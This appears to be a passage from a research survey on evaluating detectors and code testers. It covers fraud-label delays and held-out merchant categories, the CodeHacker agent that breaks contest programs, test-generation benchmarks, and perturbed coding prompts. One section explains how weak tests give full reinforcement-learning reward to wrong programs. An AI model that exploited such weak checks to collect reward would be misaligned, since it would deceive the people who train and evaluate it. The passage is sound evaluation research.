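A category that appears in the training data without any labelled fraud may be worse than one that is absent, because the model learns to treat it as safe. Suppose the data contain 5,000 payments in a category and no known frauds. With the same settings as before, the category's smoothed rate is 0.033%, a sixth of the rate for an unseen category.

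That lesson is correct only if the labels are complete. *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy* (Dhama, 2026) lists several reasons why labels are missing, late or wrong. A declined payment produces no chargeback, the reversal that a bank files when a cardholder disputes a payment. Some victims never report fraud, and others report it months later. Some cardholders dispute purchases they made themselves, which creates false fraud labels.

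Dhama gives an example in which the detector lets through 60% of card-theft payments, victims report 75% of those, and 85% of the reports arrive in time, so only 38% of the frauds get fraud labels. These numbers are illustrative, and the detector would probably let through more than 60% in an unfamiliar category. If it let through 40 of 50 frauds there, about 25 would get fraud labels with the other two percentages unchanged. The remaining 15 or so would enter the training data as legitimate payments.

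Han and colleagues measured the delay directly, using payments from April and May 2026.

| Days after the payment | Share of fraud labels that had arrived |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.7% |
| 90 | 93.9% |
| 120 | 98.3% |

The percentages count only labels that had arrived by late October, so the real delays may be slightly longer. If a bank retrains its detector on everything up to yesterday, it has fewer than two-thirds of the labels for the latest month. If it waits three months, it has most of them, but a new merchant category stays out of training for longer.

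Other accounts of the labeling delay differ. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes fraud labels as arriving quickly, while a bank accepts most payments as genuine only after a fixed period. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reports delays of weeks to months, and labels that stay incomplete. Both can be true, because many victims notice fraud within days but others take much longer. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period", and reports that confirming a possible problem can take six months or longer after it is noticed.

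### Holding out one category at a time

A bank can imitate a new category by hiding one that it already knows. The test has four steps:

1. Remove every payment in the category from the training data, along with any feature computed from its fraud labels, such as a merchant's fraud rate. Keep each card's payment counts, because the bank would have those in real use.
2. Retrain the detector and set its threshold using only the remaining categories.
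3. Score the hidden category's frauds and its legitimate purchases separately. The frauds give the recall, and the legitimate purchases give the false-alarm rate.
4. Repeat the test with the category included in training, once with a random split of the payments and once with a split by time.

Some merchant categories are hard even for a model trained on them, so it matters to compare recall on the same category with and without it in the training data. If recall on electronics fraud is 20% when electronics is hidden and 30% when it is included, unfamiliarity accounts for only ten points of the shortfall. It would account for most of the shortfall if including electronics raised recall to 90%.

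Splitting the data by time tests the detector on whatever happened to change, which may not include a new merchant category. Dervovic, Amiri and Cashmore (2023) say in *Value Detection Rate* that in practice the training data come from before a certain date and the test data from just after it. The result can depend heavily on the dates. In the production data that *SR-Fraud* (2026) uses, the number of frauds jumped from 90 in the seventh week to 235 in the eighth, which accounted for 29% of the frauds in a nine-week test.

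Two variations are worth the extra computing time. The first removes only the hidden category's frauds from training and keeps its legitimate payments, to imitate a category with no labelled fraud. The second removes the merchant category field from the detector's inputs, to test whether the field is worth including. A detector without it may do worse in known categories but better in new ones.

Small samples limit what the test can establish. If the detector catches 10 of 50 hidden frauds, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 11% to 33%. This interval is well below 90%, but it is too wide for comparing two fairly similar models.

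Searches of arXiv found no experiment that holds out merchant categories, though one may exist elsewhere. The simulated Sparkov payments would be a convenient place to start. They cover 1,000 customers and 800 merchants over two years and include 9,651 frauds, according to *Unsupervised Quantum Anomaly Detection on Noisy Quantum Processors* (2024). *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) already splits the data by time, with 2,145 frauds in the final period. But because the frauds are simulated, a test on held-out categories would partly measure how similar the simulator's designers made fraud in different categories.

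### Evidence from neighbouring problems

The closest experiment comes from network security. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained detectors to distinguish attacks from harmless traffic, withholding one of six attack families from training at a time. The detection threshold allowed false alarms on about 1% of harmless traffic. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected, and the figures for withheld families are averages over all six.

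| Detector | Known families, random split | Known families, time split | Hidden family, random split | Hidden family, time split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 99.5 | 76.2 | 69.6 |
| XGBoost | 100.0 | 99.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 96.2 | 25.8 | 18.2 |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9 | – | 22.8 | – |

Results on the random and time splits showed no sign of the collapse. The detectors also had similar scores on known families, although the random forest caught more than three times as many hidden attacks as the FT-Transformer.

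Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, with the hidden families only as a check. The substitute failed because the detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of known attacks even under the strongest alterations that counted towards the score. A bank that searches for failures by altering frauds in known categories should therefore not assume that the result also covers new categories.

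The drop for payments could be smaller or larger than Zaro's. A thief in a new merchant category may make much the same hurried sequence of large purchases as elsewhere, whereas a hidden attack family is a different kind of attack. But the legitimate purchases in a new category are also unfamiliar, unlike Zaro's harmless traffic, so the false-alarm rate may change too.

Performance fell less in a study of online shopping. In *CATeye*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied discount-voucher abuse on Lazada, a Southeast Asian shopping site. They trained models on Indonesian orders from the first five days of May 2025, then tested them on later days in Indonesia and in Vietnam, which was absent from training. An ordinary model's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) averaged about 79% on the Indonesian days and 77% on the Vietnamese ones. CATeye, which learns to ignore attributes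 and links that aren't stable from day to day, averaged about 84% and 80%.

Performance therefore dropped only a few points more on an unseen country than on later dates. But the labels came from experts' rules, and if those rules were similar in both countries, a model that had learned them in Indonesia would also do well in Vietnam. It could still miss a form of abuse that the rules don't cover.

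One possible remedy is to describe a new category in words or numbers instead of giving it only a code. In *INTENT*, information about new items helped little on four of five data sets. It helped more on the fifth, which had unusually rich descriptions. This evidence is indirect because the data concern products and videos rather than fraud.

### When a thief chooses the category

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 frauds, with 950 in known merchant categories and 50 in a category that was absent from training. If the detector catches 90% of the first group (855) and 20% of the second (10), its overall recall is 86.5%. Few banks would be alarmed by this drop of 3.5 percentage points from its recall on the known categories.

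A thief who shops only in the new category faces a recall of 20%. If a share q of all frauds moves there, the overall recall is

$$0.9(1-q) + 0.2q = 0.9 - 0.7q$$

This gives the original 86.5% at q = 5% and 55% at q = 50%. The drop comes entirely from the thieves' choices, because the detector makes the same decisions on the same kinds of payment in both cases.

The change matters even more to the thief. Suppose he loses a card at its first refused payment and each decision is independent. In a known category, where one payment in ten gets through, he makes an average of 0.11 successful payments per card. In the new category he makes four, or 36 times as many.

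A fraudster doesn't need to know what the detector's training data contained. If he tries one card in each of 20 categories and only one of them is new to the detector, he loses about 17 cards. About two of the known categories will also let a payment through by luck, so he has to retry the categories that worked. This search is expensive, but he does it only once and can then use the weak category until the bank reacts. FRAUD-RLA, an attack by Lunghi and colleagues, uses much the same strategy of repeating whatever has already worked.

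A thief may make his first payment in a merchant category the model never saw by chance. His use of the category becomes an attack on the model only if he returns because that payment went through. The bank can't tell the two payments apart from their records, and it may not have a fraud label for the first until a month or two after the second.

Counting frauds can also hide how much money is lost. Dervovic and colleagues define the value detection rate as the share of fraudulent money that a detector catches. Suppose the average fraud is $100 in the known categories and $400 in the new one. The detector then stops $89,500 of the $115,000 in fraud, so its value detection rate is 78%, although its recall is still 86.5%.

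### Why unfamiliar payments are a poor substitute for fraud

If the detector is weak on unfamiliar purchases, the bank might flag them all. Suppose 10,000 purchases fall in the new category and 50 are fraudulent. Flagging everything catches all 50 but also stops 9,950 legitimate purchases, so the precision is 0.5%.

Few banks could accept that many interventions. Ant International's system intervenes on 0.5% of payments, because each intervention inconveniences a legitimate customer. A bank with the same limit could intervene on 5,000 out of a million payments, but the new category alone would need 10,000 interventions.

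A useful detector has to separate fraud from legitimate purchases within the new category. If it catches 40 of the 50 frauds, it can raise at most 160 false alarms, or 1.6% of the category's legitimate purchases, and still reach 20% precision. Unfamiliarity can't distinguish fraud from legitimate purchases if every purchase in the category is unfamiliar for the same reason.

*ChequeMark*, by Xu, Yu and colleagues at the Royal Bank of Canada (2026), tests a compromise that combines XGBoost with a model of the links between clients and an isolation forest, which scores clients by how easily random splits separate them from everyone else. The researchers ran the combination on simulated business clients who deposit cheques, flagging the riskiest 3%. For a second test, they raised the share of clients with accounts less than 18 months old from 5.6% to 20.7%.

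XGBoost's recall fell from 94.3% to 89.8%, while the combination's fell from 94.3% to 90.9%. These percentages correspond to XGBoost catching 79 of the 88 frauds in the second test and the combination catching 80. A difference of one fraud is too small to support Xu and colleagues' claim that the combination is more robust. The test was also much milder than hiding a merchant category, because new accounts were under-represented in the training data rather than absent.

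The isolation forest did poorly on its own. Only 14% of the clients it flagged in the first test and 20% in the second were fraudulent, compared with 81% and 77% for XGBoost. Random flagging would give 2.6%, so the clients it flagged as unusual were riskier than average, but most were honest. Zaro similarly found that detectors trained only on harmless traffic did not close the gap on hidden attack families.

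Looking for a specific kind of anomaly works better. In *FRAUDGUESS*, Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos (2025) reasoned that fraudsters who automate their payments leave repetitive traces. For each card in a financial institution's data, they counted the payments, distinct amounts and distinct gaps between payments, and calculated the median amount. They plotted these features in pairs and marked the outlying cards by hand.

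This revealed three behaviours that the institution's experts didn't know about. The first was repeating both the timing and the amount of payments, the second was making very small payments at regular intervals, and the third was repeating only the timing. The experts judged the first two fraudulent or highly suspicious. One card was used for 66 payments in a day, mostly of $0.99 to the same small merchant and about three minutes apart. The institution had considered them honest until the researchers alerted it.

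These frauds were new in their behaviour rather than their merchant category, and the signs that exposed them don't depend on the category. A card charged $0.99 every three minutes looks odd at any merchant. The method would miss a thief who makes one large purchase in a new category, and the published results don't include the number of frauds it missed.

A bank can also investigate unfamiliar purchases instead of refusing them. It might ask for an extra identity check, set a lower spending limit, or have investigators review some of the purchases to obtain labels early. Random reviews find few frauds; if 50 of 10,000 purchases are fraudulent, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none. Reviewing the purchases that the detector scores highest should find more, but it won't reveal the frauds that the detector misses.

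Before relying on a new model for small merchants, Ant International spent eight weeks scoring their payments without letting any of the compared models intervene. This avoided the usual problem that a blocked payment can't produce a chargeback. The 0.5% of payments that the new model ranked riskiest contained 29.8% of the frauds, compared with 7.4% for the previous XGBoost system. A bank could use the same approach to measure recall fairly in a new category, but it would have to let fraudulent payments through during the test.

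Using unlabelled data can reduce the number of fraud labels a model needs. Han and colleagues first trained their model on millions of unlabelled payment histories, then adapted it to a digital-wallet business with only 76 labelled frauds. It caught 27.8% of the frauds within the 0.5% limit, against 10.4% for the same network trained from scratch on all 732 labelled frauds. The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers used another 807 labelled frauds to choose its settings. At the delays they measured, a new category with 50 reported frauds a month would need more than two months to supply even 76 labels.

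## Program inputs that the specification allows and the visible tests omit

The organisers of a programming contest can check a program's output within seconds because they have a reference solution to run on the same input, whereas a bank may wait months to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. Codeforces, a website that hosts such contests, therefore awards points to contestants who find an input that breaks a rival's program after the program has passed the initial tests. Contestants call this a hack. Codeforces runs the input only if a validator confirms that it obeys the problem's rules. The attacker loses points if the hack fails, as Hort and Moonen explain in *Codehacks* (2025).

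### Three conditions for a hack

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, built a language-model agent that hacks programs automatically. They count a hack as successful only if it meets three conditions:

- The input satisfies every constraint in the problem statement.
- The reference solution handles the input correctly.
- The target program gives a wrong answer, crashes, or exceeds the time or memory limit.

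The specification for the earlier task, printing the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list, might also limit each number to between −2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000. Suppose a programmer stores everything as 32-bit integers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Every allowed number fits, but the difference between two of them may not. On most systems, a difference that is too large wraps around and comes out $2^{32}$ too low. The reference solution avoids this by using 64-bit integers.

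| List | Valid? | Reference solution prints | Target program prints | What the test shows |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 3, 8, 5, 1, 9 | Yes | 8 | 8 | The program passes a visible test |
| −2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000 | Yes | 4,000,000,000 | −294,967,296 | A real bug |
| 0 and 3,000,000,000 | No | 3,000,000,000 | A wrong number | Nothing |

The invalid list meets the other two conditions, so a tester who only compared the two outputs would report a bug. The program does have a bug, but the invalid list isn't evidence of it. A correct program that read its input as 32-bit numbers and computed the difference in 64 bits would also fail on that list.

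On a problem with one right answer, the condition on the reference solution can catch a crash or a timeout but not a wrong number, because the expected output comes from running that solution. If the reference solution also used 32-bit integers, both programs would print −294,967,296 and the target would pass.

### A million attempted hacks

Hort and Moonen collected the records of 1,002,339 hacking attempts on Codeforces. Of these, 393,382 succeeded (39.2%, although the paper gives 42.1%). Another 15.4% failed because the input broke the problem's rules, so even people competing for points often submit invalid inputs. Most successful hacks made the program give a wrong answer, and the next largest group made it exceed its time limit.

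The published Codehacks dataset contains 288,617 successful hacks for 5,578 problems. Hort and Moonen dropped another 104,765 hacks that they couldn't reproduce because Codeforces shortens long inputs in its records. This probably removed many of the time-limit hacks, since a slow program often fails only on the largest inputs allowed. The dataset also has source code for only 2,196 of the hacked programs, so it is better suited to teaching a model what failure-inducing inputs look like than to studying why particular programs fail.

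The number of hacks on a problem also depends on how good its initial tests were, so many hacks may only mean that the problem had few tests. Hort and Moonen cite an audit of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, in which randomly generated tests exposed wrongly accepted programs on 43.1% of 939 problems. Random testing did well there partly because the audit covered about 540,000 accepted programs, so each problem had hundreds of programs that might contain a bug.

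Benchmarks for coding models had the same weakness. EvalPlus (2023) added tests to HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of short programming tasks. It prompted ChatGPT for interesting inputs, then altered them automatically to produce many more. The added tests substantially reduced the share of model-written programs that passed, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026).

### How CodeHacker prepares its validator and checker

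EvalPlus adds tests for a task, whereas CodeHacker looks for an input that breaks one particular program. CodeHacker first checks its own tools. A language model writes a validator from the problem's constraints, then tries to break it with an invalid input that it should reject and an unusual but valid input that it should accept. If the validator gets either wrong, the model rewrites it using the failed examples. The process stops after a set number of consecutive attempts find no error.

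Shi and colleagues found both kinds of error in CodeContests+, a public collection of contest problems with tests. One problem involves blocks of memory of size $2^b$, with b between 0 and 29. The existing validator required b to be at least 1, so no test could include a block of size 1, and a program that mishandled such blocks would pass.

Another problem concerns a party with up to 2,000 guests and at most 100,000 pairs of friends, but its validator allowed all 1,999,000 possible pairs. A correct program that is fast enough for 100,000 pairs might run out of time on nearly two million, and the tester would wrongly reject it.

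CodeHacker treats the checker, the program that decides whether an output is right, in the same way. On many problems, a checker only has to compare the output with the reference solution's, but other problems have several right outputs. One Codeforces problem asks for a phone number split by hyphens into groups of two or three digits, so 12345 can become either 12-345 or 123-45. A checker that accepted only the reference solution's output would reject correct programs. The checker in CodeContests+ avoids that mistake, but it would accept 12-345-, with its stray final hyphen, because it splits the line at the hyphens and doesn't check whether anything follows the last one.

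To find faults in a checker, the model produces an incorrect output that resembles a correct one, and a correct output that differs from the reference. If the model is wrong about which output is correct, it will make a good checker worse. Shi and colleagues therefore restrict these attacks to small inputs, require the model to work out the answer step by step, and have a separate model check the result.

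People still have to write or repair the validator or checker in under 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems. For example, a problem may allow only graphs that contain a path visiting every point exactly once. Nobody knows a fast way to check that in general, so deciding whether an input is valid can be harder than solving the problem.

### How it attacks a program

Next, a CodeHacker component called the Code Analyst reads the target program and can also run it. For example, it can test whether the program fails on graphs with disconnected parts by running it on two isolated points. It can also use Python to count how many steps the program would take on the largest input, or to check whether an intermediate value would be too large to store.

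The agent can turn a suspected weakness into a test in several ways. One is stress testing, which uses the largest inputs and extreme structures, such as a graph in which every point is connected to every other. Another is to have the language model reason about the suspected bug and write an input that targets it. In both cases, the model can write a program that generates the input, because a test with 100,000 lines would be too long for it to write out directly.

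The remaining method targets programs that compare strings by their hashes, which are numbers computed from the strings. This is faster than comparing every character, but two different strings can have the same hash. A common type is the polynomial rolling hash:

$$h(a) = \sum_{j=0}^{L-1} a_j q^j \pmod p$$

Here $a_j$ is the number of the letter at position j, L is the string's length, and q and p are constants in the program. If the letters are numbered from 0 and q is 10, the strings "ka" and "ab" both hash to 10, so the program would treat them as equal. With the larger constants used in real programs, CodeHacker has to find small letter differences $d_j$, not all zero, such that $\sum d_j q^j$ is a multiple of p. It does this with lattice reduction, an algebraic method for finding short combinations of vectors.

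For other hashes, the agent generates many random strings and looks for any two with the same hash. If a hash can take M values, two random strings match with probability 1/M. But n strings form about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the chance of at least one match reaches 50% at about $1.18\sqrt{M}$ strings, or about 75,000 when M is 4 billion. A tester who tried one random pair at a time would need billions of tests to find the same bug.

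With GPT-5-Mini as the language model, CodeHacker broke 51.4% of its target programs, all of which were known to be faulty. Removing the feedback loop, which lets the agent correct inputs that don't work, reduced the success rate the most, to 46.6%. Removing the analyst or the stress tests reduced it by less than two percentage points. The hash attack applied to only about 0.4% of the programs, but it broke all of those.

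The choice of model mattered much more than any of these components. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the programs when it reasoned before answering but only 23.8% when Shi and colleagues turned its reasoning off.

### What the new tests changed

Shi and colleagues found about 6,000 problem-program pairs in CodeContests+ for which the collection's tests gave a different verdict from the recorded one. They used these pairs as the basis for a new benchmark, CodeHackerBench. They reviewed every validator and checker that CodeHacker had changed, and expert programmers inspected a random sample of 600 generated tests. All 600 were valid and broke their target programs. By the rule of three, the share of faulty tests is probably below about 0.5%.

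Shi and colleagues used two rates to measure how the tests affected verdicts. The true negative rate is the share of programs recorded as wrong that the tests reject, and the true positive rate is the share of programs recorded as correct that pass. The table shows how each addition changed the rates on 1,000 problems that need a special checker.

| Tests and tools | True negative rate | True positive rate |
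|---|---:|---:|
| Original CodeContests+ | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| With the corrected validators | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| With the corrected checkers as well | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| With the hacks as well | 96.05% | 96.38% |

Correcting the validators slightly lowered the true negative rate because some wrong programs had been failing only on invalid inputs. The hacks then caught about three-quarters of the wrong programs that still passed. On 1,000 ordinary problems, they raised the true negative rate from 85.72% to 96.31%, while the true positive rate fell from 96.02% to 95.86%.

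The gain in the true negative rate is large but may not carry over to new programs. CodeHacker writes each hack for a particular program, and the rates appear to come from the same collection of programs it attacked. A fairer test would generate hacks for some programs and count how many other programs those hacks catch.

The small fall in the true positive rate is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues attribute it to bugs in programs that the contest had wrongly accepted. That is plausible, since contests do accept faulty programs, but mistakes in the new tests could also cause the fall. Distinguishing between these explanations would require examining the rejected programs.

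When Shi and colleagues applied the new tests to coding models, the share of problems solved at the first attempt also fell, by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points across five model configurations. GPT-5-Mini went from 0.2 points behind Gemini-3.0-Flash to 0.2 points ahead. Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that GPT-5-Mini is more robust, but the change is too small to mean much.

### Training a model on the hacks

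Shi and colleagues also used the hacks in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on Codeforces problems, with a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. When the tests are weak, a wrong program can earn the full reward, and training then makes the model more likely to write similar programs. Stronger tests remove some of these mistaken rewards.

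The model was evaluated on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training | Easy, of 67 | Medium, of 68 | Hard, of 152 | Total solved at first attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None beyond the original model | 61 | 43 | 18 | 122 |
| With the original tests | 63 | 40 | 23 | 126 |
| With the hacks added | 63 | 45 | 26 | 134 |

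The model trained with the hacks solved eight more problems than the one trained with the original tests (46.7% against 43.9%). With five attempts per problem, they solved 163 and 157 respectively. This is encouraging, and memorisation is an unlikely explanation because the training and test problems came from different websites. But the difference is small enough that another training run could plausibly reverse it.

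### How well language models find failing inputs

Early results suggested that language models were poor at finding inputs that make faulty programs fail. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a set of 324 faulty Codeforces programs. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found a failing input for only 8.6% of them, although its contest rating implied that it could solve about 49% of the problems. Giving it a correct solution raised its success rate only to 9.3%.

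Sinha and colleagues made REFUTE hard on purpose by favouring programs that had passed every test the problem setters wrote and failed only on a hack, an input that a person wrote to break them. They removed 58 programs that a random generator could break within a minute, and 21 in which the contestant had deliberately planted a bug triggered by one unlikely number, perhaps as bait for hackers.

A few months later, *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) reported higher scores on TestCase-Eval, which contains 500 problems and 100,000 faulty programs. Given one attempt to break each program, the best model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded 43.8% of the time. Two human experts averaged 93.3%, though on only 20 of the problems. TestCase-Eval includes many easier bugs, so the higher model scores don't show that models had improved since REFUTE.

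Yang and colleagues also asked models to write 20 tests for a problem without seeing any faulty program. Qwen3-32B's tests together caught 95.7% of the faulty programs, close to the human experts' 97.2%. A varied set of tests therefore exposes most bugs, and models trail people mainly in working out what is wrong with a particular program.

By March 2026, newer models were also much better at finding valid inputs that expose bugs. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 173 faulty programs that other language models had written. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The model was told that the program was faulty and had to supply a valid input that exposed the bug and the correct output for that input.

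| Model | Valid input | Valid input that exposes the bug | Right output as well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 90.2% | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.8% | 72.3% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.6% | 31.8% | 26.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 86.4% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

Opus 4.6 produced fewer valid inputs than Flash-Lite but exposed more than twice as many bugs, so the share of valid inputs is a poor measure of a test generator. The share of failures would also be a poor measure if nobody checked that the inputs were valid.

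In ordinary work, a programmer rarely knows in advance that a program is faulty. When the models first had to decide whether each program was faulty, their average score fell from 61.3% to 49.9%, and Opus 4.6's score fell to 75.1%. Every program in the set was faulty, so these scores don't measure how often a model would reject correct code.

### Auditing a contest's own tests

Xie, Xie and colleagues gave coding agents a problem statement and one accepted solution in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), and asked them to write tests without seeing the programs to be tested. The researchers ran the tests on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, exposed 589 faulty programs. Five agents together exposed 906, or 4.4% of the programs tested.

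Another 1,094 programs failed only on inputs that broke the problem's rules. Without a validator, Xie and colleagues would have reported more than twice as many faulty programs, with no evidence against most of the extra ones. Some of the 1,094 may still have real bugs, because the agents didn't look for valid inputs to replace the invalid ones.

A language model also wrote the validators, using the problem statements but not the inputs they would check. Xie and colleagues used a validator only if it accepted every official test and rejected an empty input. Reviewers later checked 203 of the reported failures and overturned none.

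Of 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected, the agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, compared with 93.6% for the official tests. Random tests, with the same limit of 50 inputs per problem, caught 10.9 percentage points fewer than the official tests. The official tests also caught 1,136 faulty programs that Codex's tests missed, so a contest would do best to use both.

### When there is no reference solution

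*Who Verifies the Builder?* points out that a test needs both an input and a judgement of whether the output is correct. Most software has no reference solution to provide that judgement. A language model can provide it, but the model may be wrong.

One alternative is to run several independent programs and take the answer they agree on. Xie and colleagues used eight accepted solutions for each AtCoder problem. They then checked each reported failure against a sample of 80 accepted programs and withdrew 125 reports because most of the sample agreed with the supposedly faulty program. All but two of those reports concerned the same problem, so its original eight solutions must have shared a mistake. Voting works only if programmers tend to make different mistakes, and it requires several programs for the same task, which companies seldom have.

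Another option is to write a slow but simple solution that tries every possibility. It can handle only small inputs, but these are enough to expose many bugs. Sinha and colleagues asked models to write such a solution and compare it with the faulty program on random inputs. On average, 35% of the attempts ended with an incorrect counterexample. In 86% of those cases, the slow solution was wrong.

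Asking a language model to read the program and write the expected outputs is even riskier, because the model tends to describe what the program does instead of what it should do. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a study in which the share of faults that tests detected fell from 25% to about 14% when the tests were generated from faulty code. A model that reads the 32-bit program might well write −294,967,296 as the expected output, and the test would then pass until someone fixed the bug.

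Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, avoid this by hiding the code from the model when it judges the output. Their method, TRAILS, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the specification and lists different situations that the program should handle.
2. It writes inputs for each situation, and TRAILS runs the program on them.
3. The model sees the specification, an input and the program's output, and decides whether the output is correct.
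4. TRAILS accepts the program if the share of outputs judged correct reaches a threshold, which worked best at 80%.

In one example, a program must print the winner of a coin game in which Alice and Bob take turns. For one input, the program printed Bob. A model that was given the code accepted this answer because it followed the program's logic. Given only the specification, the input and the output, the model rejected the answer because Alice moves first and should win.

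Tambon and Papadakis measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. Across three models, TRAILS scored 0.51 to 0.66 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 when the same models judged the code directly. On a harder set of contest programs, it scored 0.25 to 0.43, compared with 0.19 to 0.33. The improvement is consistent, but the verdicts on harder programs are still unreliable. Tambon and Papadakis chose the threshold using these same results, which may slightly inflate the method's scores.

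TRAILS has a more basic weakness, which is that it can discard valid inputs. It runs each input on the program under test and discards the input if the program crashes and the model can't repair the input. One faulty program crashed whenever its first number was larger than its second, which the specification allowed. TRAILS discarded all those inputs, tested only the cases that worked, and accepted the program. A validator written from the specification alone, like those that Xie and colleagues used, wouldn't have this problem.

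The threshold can also hide a rare bug. TRAILS uses at most nine inputs, three for each of three situations. If the model correctly judges eight outputs right and one wrong, the program scores 89% and passes. Tolerating one failure makes sense when the model's individual judgements are unreliable, but in a contest, one confirmed failure is enough to reject a program. A tester could use TRAILS to find suspicious outputs and then have a person check each one.

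### When several outputs are right, or the specification is unclear

Most researchers leave out problems with several right outputs. Sinha and colleagues removed 152 of their 647 original problems because those problems allowed several outputs or required the program to interact with a grader. Yang and colleagues also excluded problems with several right outputs, as did Xie and colleagues. These studies' results may therefore be too optimistic for tasks such as planning a route, where two different answers can be equally good. CodeHacker covers such problems, but only because so much work went into its checker.

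An unclear specification is harder to deal with, because testing can't show what its author meant. If the specification for the list program didn't limit the size of the numbers, a tester couldn't say whether failing on 3,000,000,000 was a bug. The reference solution's output wouldn't settle the question, because a program can handle inputs it isn't required to. Similarly, Xie and colleagues excluded all time-limit failures from their count of bugs because they couldn't tell how slow a solution the problem setters had meant to allow.

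A tester can ask the specification's author or leave out the disputed input. A language model can fill in the missing rule, but its guess may become a test that correct programs fail. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) therefore reports both the bugs each method catches and its false alarms on correct code, and concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human.

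## Changed coding prompts and tests that do not match them

A failing input exposes a bug in one finished program. To test the coding model, a tester changes the prompt, has the model write a new program and runs the grading tests on it. If the score drops, either the model handled the change badly or the tests no longer match the prompt.

### When a prompt is valid

A coding prompt is valid if it specifies which outputs are correct for every input the program must accept, and if the grading tests accept every program that produces correct outputs for those inputs. Even a clear prompt is invalid if the tests call a function by a name that isn't in the prompt. A validator for program inputs can't detect this mismatch, because the inputs may all be legal.

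Suppose the prompt for the earlier task, which uses a list of 1 to 100,000 whole numbers, asks for a function called `spread` that returns the largest number minus the smallest. A tester could change the prompt in several ways.

| Change | Example | What the tests should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Return how far apart the highest and lowest numbers are" | Stay the same |
| Typing errors | "Retrun the diffrence betwen the largest and smallest" | Stay the same |
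| Renaming | The function is now called `qzvmtk` | Call the new name and expect the same outputs |
| New requirement | Return the difference between the largest and second-largest | Expect new outputs |
| Unfamiliar tools | Write the program in an obscure language | Run that language and expect the same outputs |
| Missing requirement | The prompt no longer gives the list's minimum length | Leave out any list that may no longer be allowed |

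Rewording, renaming and typing errors are semantics-preserving as long as the prompt stays readable and unambiguous.

### Rewording, typing errors and missing requirements

In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied more than 30 kinds of change to prompts from HumanEval and MBPP. They chose changes that programmers make in practice, such as typos and synonyms, and applied them at random instead of searching for ones that broke the model. They made five versions of each prompt for each kind of change. A model passed a task only if it solved every version of every change in a category. By this measure, the best model, CodeGen-16B, passed 21.3% of the HumanEval tasks after changes to function names and 12.8% after changes to the descriptions, compared with the 30.5% it solved with the original wording.

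Those drops are much larger than a typical user would see. There were ten kinds of change to descriptions, so passing one task could require solving 50 prompts. A model with an independent 98% chance of solving each prompt would solve all 50 only 36% of the time.

Five annotators compared 150 changed prompts with the originals to check that the changes kept the meaning. A majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of them. The other 10% could greatly affect the score, because one prompt with a changed meaning is enough to fail a task. For example, a synonym change turned words "at least 4 characters long in a string" into words that "equal at least 4 character long in a chain".

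In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, one attempt at each of 164 short HumanEval tasks and 1,055 LiveCodeBench contest problems. With the original prompts, the models solved an average of 73.1% of the HumanEval tasks and 24.4% of the LiveCodeBench problems. The table shows the average drop in percentage points when the prompts were changed, calculated from the published scores.

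| Change | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vaguer wording and names | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| Typing and formatting errors | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| One requirement removed | 11.8 | 0.9 |

GPT-5-mini wrote the changes, and a different language model checked whether each one followed the rules, such as keeping the task the same when making the wording vaguer. Three researchers checked a sample of 100 changes and agreed with the second model on 97%.

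Removing a requirement caused the largest drops, partly because the tests were not changed to match the new prompts. One problem asked for the smallest possible sum of a list of distinct positive integers in which no two add up to k. The changed prompt left out "distinct positive". Once negative numbers are allowed, there is no smallest sum, so the worked examples are the only guide to the answers the tests accept.

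Akli and colleagues attribute the smaller drops on LiveCodeBench to contest problems repeating much of their information across prose, limits and examples. That is plausible, but HumanEval is also easier and models are more likely to have memorised it, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The low starting scores on LiveCodeBench don't fully explain the difference either, because removing a requirement lowered scores there by about 4% of their original value, compared with 16% on HumanEval.

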